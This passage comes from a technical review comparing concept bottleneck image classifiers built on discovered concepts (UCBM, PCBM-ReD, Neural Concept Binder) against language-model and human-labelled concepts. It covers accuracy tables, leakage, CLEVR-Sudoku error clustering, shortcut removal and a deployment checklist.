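Using discovered concepts does not by itself explain Mechanistic CBM's accuracy, because DN-CBM also uses them and is the least accurate method at an NCC of 5. Mechanistic CBM starts from a network already trained to classify the images in question, whereas DN-CBM works only with CLIP. Mechanistic CBM also trains a new layer on GPT-4.1's labels instead of feeding the SAE's units directly to the classifier, as DN-CBM does.

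Accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on these labels. Replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy at an NCC of 5 from 72.2% to 56.8%, below that of Label-free CBM. Accuracy fell much less on CUB, to 71.4%, and on the skin lesions, to 69.3%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that these two datasets may be more prone to leakage, because separating fewer classes takes less information. If so, the classifier can do well on them even with poor concepts.

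This comparison shows that discovered concepts can outperform language-model concepts if a strong model labels the discovered ones. It does not include a classifier with human-labelled concepts, so it does not show how discovered concepts would compare with CUB's own attributes.

### UCBM and selection by image

Schrodi and colleagues limit the number of concepts per image instead of the number per class. Their unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) uses the non-negative directions that CRAFT finds. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, subtracts a learned offset, keeps the k highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. A linear layer predicts the class from the remaining scores. During training, the method drops concepts at random because early versions relied too heavily on a single one.

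The next table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of concepts that influence a typical decision. Places-365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Method | Source of the concepts | ImageNet | CUB | Places-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | none | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| UCBM | discovered | 79.3% (1.4%) | 75.0% (32%) | 51.2% (9%) |
| UCBM without selection | discovered | 79.8% (100%) | 75.2% (100%) | 52.4% (100%) |
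| Label-free CBM | language model | 78.1% (94%) | 74.4% (100%) | 50.7% (91%) |
| VLG-CBM, NEC of 5 | language model | 78.8% (70%) | 75.4% (99%) | 51.7% (63%) |
| Post-hoc CBM | people | – | 60.1% (100%) | – |

The comparison doesn't match sparsity, which favours the baselines because they use far more concepts. On ImageNet, UCBM uses 42 of its 3,000 concepts per picture and still beats both language-model methods. VLG-CBM is slightly ahead on the other two datasets. However, De Santis and colleagues found that this original version of VLG-CBM does nearly as well as the black box on CUB even with meaningless concept names, so its lead there is weak evidence for its concepts.

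Schrodi and colleagues ran their own control with random concepts. As k shrank, accuracy with random concepts dropped quickly, while accuracy with discovered ones stayed high. A small k therefore limits leakage. They also checked that the scores respond to image content. When they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the similarity to the blade concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

In a user study, participants strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to those of Label-free CBM when asked which were easier to understand. Label-free CBM often bases its decisions on concepts that are associated with the class but absent from the image. For example, its explanation for one image of a limousine included "wealthy person" and "wedding". The study did not test whether people could predict the classifier's errors.

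UCBM's concepts come with example images but no names. Schrodi and colleagues tried naming them with GPT-4o, but many names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, and the researchers had to correct those by hand.

Schrodi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to repair individual errors. They gave it a misclassified picture with its five strongest concepts, and it proposed changes to the final layer's weights. Some changes were so strong that they broke other predictions, so the researchers scaled each one down using the training set. The three examples they show were then classified correctly, including a flamingo that the model had called a goose. Overall test accuracy rose by at most 0.006 percentage points, or three of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. Editing weights can therefore fix a particular error without much damage to other predictions, but it doesn't make the classifier noticeably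 better overall.

### PCBM-ReD

Gong and colleagues' method, PCBM-ReD (post-hoc concept bottleneck model via representation decomposition), rebuilds CLIP's image vectors from the text vectors of discovered concepts. A linear layer then predicts the class from the rebuilt vector. The table's last column is the average over 11 datasets.

| Method | Source of the concepts | CUB | ImageNet | Skin lesions | Average |
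|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP | none | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | discovered, named by language models | 84.8% | 84.5% | 81.4% | 87.0% |
| LaBo | language model | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| Res-CBM | language model, plus added concepts | 79.3% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 83.4% |

PCBM-ReD loses only 0.4 percentage points to the unrestricted classifier on average. But it may use at least 650 concepts for each image, and Gong and colleagues don't match the number across methods. With so many concepts, the image vector rebuilt from them is almost the same as the original. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with the class names, and replacing its image vectors with the rebuilt ones changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on any of the 11 datasets. The bottleneck evidently preserves nearly all the information in the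 image vector, which helps accuracy but makes that accuracy poor evidence that a person could follow a decision from a few named concepts.

Other results suggest that far fewer concepts might be enough. On three of the datasets, accuracy had nearly levelled off at a total of 300 concepts and was still reasonable with 50. The discovered concepts also did better than equally large sets of concepts from a language model or from WordNet, a dictionary database. A test with five or ten concepts per decision would show how much of this advantage remains when explanations are short enough to read.

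Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations that listed an image's top three concepts. PCBM-ReD scored higher than LaBo on whether the concepts were visible, whether they described the image, and whether they gave a reason for the prediction. It scored lower on food, where a language model can list typical ingredients but an image model has to describe something chopped and cooked. The study used only correctly classified images, so the ratings don't cover explanations of errors.

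Accuracy in different papers isn't directly comparable, because the image models differ. The gap to each paper's own black box is more informative. On ImageNet:

| Method | Concepts behind a decision | Gap to the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic CBM | about 5 per class | 4.0 points |
| UCBM | 42 in total | 1.6 points |
| PCBM-ReD | at least 650 in total | none (0.6 points better) |

The gap shrinks as the number of concepts grows. DN-CBM shows the same effect more strongly. With a CLIP ResNet50 encoder, it reached 68.4% on CUB in a comparison by Gong and colleagues that set no common NCC limit, but only 38.2% at an NCC of 5 in tests by De Santis and colleagues. The papers also differ in training images and other settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 30-point drop.

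### Comparisons with human-labelled concepts

Two of these papers include a bottleneck with human-labelled concepts, both on CUB. The table also lists the original result of Koh and colleagues, described at the start.

| Comparison | Discovered | Labelled by people | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | 75.0% | 60.1% | 76.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | 72.0% | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| Koh and colleagues, joint training | – | 80.1% | 82.5% |

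Discovered concepts clearly outperform supervised ones in both direct comparisons. But the human-labelled bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, whose whole network was trained on the concept labels, was more accurate than either bottleneck built on discovered concepts and came within 2.4 points of its black-box counterpart. The Post-hoc CBM that Schrodi and colleagues tested leaves the image model unchanged, so the labelled concepts have to be found in the model's existing activations. This favours discovered directions, because they come from those same activations.

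The number of concepts may also affect accuracy. The human list has a fixed length, whereas Schrodi and colleagues tried up to five discovered concepts per class and found that accuracy rose with the number. Koh and colleagues used the same concept labels for every bird of a species, which makes leakage easier, so their 80.1% may also be inflated.

The evidence suggests that discovered concepts predict bird species better than the human attributes do when the image model has to stay unchanged. If the whole network can be trained and labels exist, this advantage may disappear. Comparing both kinds of concept with the same image model and the same number of concepts per decision would settle the matter, but none of these papers reports such a test.

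### CLEVR-Sudoku

*Neural Concept Binder* introduces CLEVR-Sudoku to test discovered concepts in a program that follows exact rules. Unlike a classifier, such a program can't compensate for a bad concept score by giving it less weight.

Each puzzle is an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All objects for one digit share certain attributes, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The digits differ only in colour and shape in the CLEVR-Easy version, and also in size and material in the CLEVR version. Each puzzle comes with one, three, five or ten example pictures for each digit. There are 1,000 puzzles per version, and in the main test each has 51 pictures and 30 empty cells.

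The solver works in three steps:

1. Encode the example pictures as symbols, and train a decision tree to predict the digit from them.
2. Use the tree to read the 51 pictures in the grid.
3. Fill the empty cells with an ordinary Sudoku algorithm, which rules out impossible digits and tries the rest.

The baseline with supervised concepts is a slot attention encoder trained on the true attributes of every object. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with each number of examples per digit. The simulated person is the decision tree described earlier, which had access to the correct attributes and proposed only deletions.

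| Concepts | Easy, 1 | Easy, 3 | Easy, 5 | Easy, 10 | CLEVR, 1 | CLEVR, 3 | CLEVR, 5 | CLEVR, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised | 35 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 55 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Discovered | 6 | 47 | 55 | 63 | 0 | 12 | 27 | 38 |
| Discovered, corrected by GPT-4 | 35 | 48 | 54 | 62 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Discovered, corrected by a simulated person | 54 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 3 | 36 | 45 | 49 |

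With the true attributes, the solver never failed, even with one example per digit, so all failures came from errors in reading the images. SysBinder's own prototypes, used as symbols without the Binder's clustering, solved no puzzles. Their error rate on the digits was 87% to 89%, about the same as guessing among nine.

*Neural Concept Binder* reports that, with ten examples, solvers using discovered concepts solved about 50% of puzzles, averaged over CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR, and those using supervised concepts solved about 61%. Discovered concepts did better on CLEVR-Easy (63% to 44%) but much worse on CLEVR (38% to 78%).

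The paper attributes the CLEVR-Easy result to many digits sharing a colour or a shape, so a supervised model that confuses one attribute easily confuses two digits. The Binder often has several symbols for the same attribute, which may reduce the effect of such mistakes. But its results come from only three trained models, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points in both versions, so its lead on CLEVR-Easy could be due to chance. Its deficit on CLEVR is larger and is consistent with the digits there depending on four attributes.

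Corrections helped most when there were few examples. On CLEVR-Easy with one example per digit, GPT-4's edits raised the share of solved puzzles from 6% to 35%, and the simulated person's deletions raised it to 54%. On CLEVR with ten examples, GPT-4's edits lowered the share from 38% to 28%. With ten examples, a decision tree can learn without edits that two symbols mean the same thing, but it can't recover a distinction that a bad edit has removed.

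Replacing a whole model can help more than editing its symbols. When the paper excluded models whose encodings looked poor on inspection, a solver using the corrected concepts solved 73% of the CLEVR puzzles with ten examples, close to the 78% achieved with supervision. Excluding such models made almost no difference on CLEVR-Easy.

### Why small errors matter so much

A single misread picture usually makes a puzzle unsolvable. If each reading is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 51 are correct in

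$$0.98^{51} \approx 36\%$$

of puzzles. A puzzle with 50 empty cells is harder for a person but easier for this system, because it has only 31 pictures to read, and 0.98³¹ is about 53%. The results show the same pattern. With five examples per digit on CLEVR-Easy, discovered concepts solved 50% of puzzles with 10 empty cells, 55% with 30, and 65% with 50.

The paper also reports how often each method misread a digit, so we can check whether errors were independent. With ten examples:

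| Concepts | Digits misread | Solved if errors were independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered, CLEVR-Easy | 1.35% | 50% | 63% |
| Supervised, CLEVR-Easy | 4.55% | 9% | 44% |
| Discovered, CLEVR | 4.49% | 10% | 38% |
| Supervised, CLEVR | 1.30% | 51% | 78% |

Every method solved more puzzles than it would have if its errors were independent, so the errors must cluster in certain puzzles. This makes sense because a puzzle has five or six pictures of each digit, and a tree that has learned the wrong rule for 7 will misread most of the 7s. Averaging results over trained models that differ in accuracy adds to the clustering. Average accuracy per reading is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole task succeeds, and it's better to measure task success directly.

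Errors in Sudoku are usually detectable, because a misread digit tends to break a rule and the algorithm then finds no solution. A program could respond by asking a person to check the least certain pictures. Many applications have no such rules, so a car's vision system could mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post without producing a contradiction.

### CLEVR-Hans3 and the removal of a shortcut

*Neural Concept Binder* also tests discovered concepts in a neural classifier. CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of CLEVR scenes in three classes, each defined by the attributes of its objects, such as "contains a large grey cube and a large cylinder". The classifier receives either the Binder's symbols or the output of the supervised encoder. When training and test images followed the same rules, it did equally well with both inputs, classifying more than 95% of images correctly. Either the symbols lost little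 of the information that determines the classes, or the classifier, unlike the Sudoku solver, could compensate for what was lost.

A second experiment built a shortcut into a simpler version of the data, with one object per class rule. Images in the first class contain a large cube, which was always grey in the training images but could be any colour in the test images. The classifier got 99.2% right on validation images with the same bias but only 79.3% on the test images, apparently because it had learned "grey" instead of "large cube". If the classes were equally common and nearly all the new errors fell in the first class, the classifier recognised fewer than 40% of that class.

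The paper tries two remedies:

- A person marks the symbols that the classifier shouldn't use, and further training penalises the classifier whenever its explanation relies on them.
- A person sets the symbols for grey to zero in every image, and the classifier trains again without them.

Both methods improved accuracy on the test images, and setting the symbols to zero worked better. It is also simpler because it needs no extra loss term, and it prevents the classifier from using the removed information. But it works only if someone finds every symbol that carries the shortcut. The Binder can have several symbols for grey, one of which also covers red. Removing that symbol loses some information about red, but keeping it leaves part of the shortcut in place.

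The experiment used only one trained model, and the shortcut was a colour that the Binder had already turned into symbols. Shortcuts in photographs, such as a type of background or the style of a camera, can be harder to isolate. If no unit or symbol represents the shortcut, there is nothing to set to zero, though a linear probe may supply a direction to remove.

### A checklist for deployment

1. Write down what each concept must mean for the program's rules to be correct, and whether a false alarm or a miss does more harm. If the program needs only a few known concepts, label examples and extract those concepts directly.
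2. Label a random sample of images from the place where the system will run. Measure false alarms and misses separately for each concept, at the threshold the program will use. Even 300 images without an error only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.
3. Work out how accurate each reading has to be. If a task depends on 51 independent readings and must succeed 95% of the time, each reading has to be right 99.9% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 error-free test images to demonstrate this. Then measure how often the whole task succeeds, since errors may cluster.
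4. Compare the system with the black box, with human-labelled concepts on the same image model, and with random concept names. Use the same number of concepts per decision for every concept-based method, and say how you counted them. If random names do about as well, don't present the concepts as explanations.
5. Test on images that break the likely shortcuts, such as large cubes that aren't grey. A validation set with the same bias as the training set will not reveal them.
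6. Overwrite individual concepts with their correct values and check that decisions improve. If they get worse, look for leakage.
7. Let the system decline to answer. Suitable warnings include an encoding far from every stored example, a concept score close to its threshold, and a set of readings that breaks a known rule.
8. Train the discovery method with several random seeds and test the whole task with each. If results vary as much as they did in CLEVR-Sudoku, choose a model on separate validation images and report the variation.
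9. Store the image model, dictionary, names, thresholds and edits together as one version. Repeat the tests after any change, because a retrained encoder can give an old symbol a new meaning.
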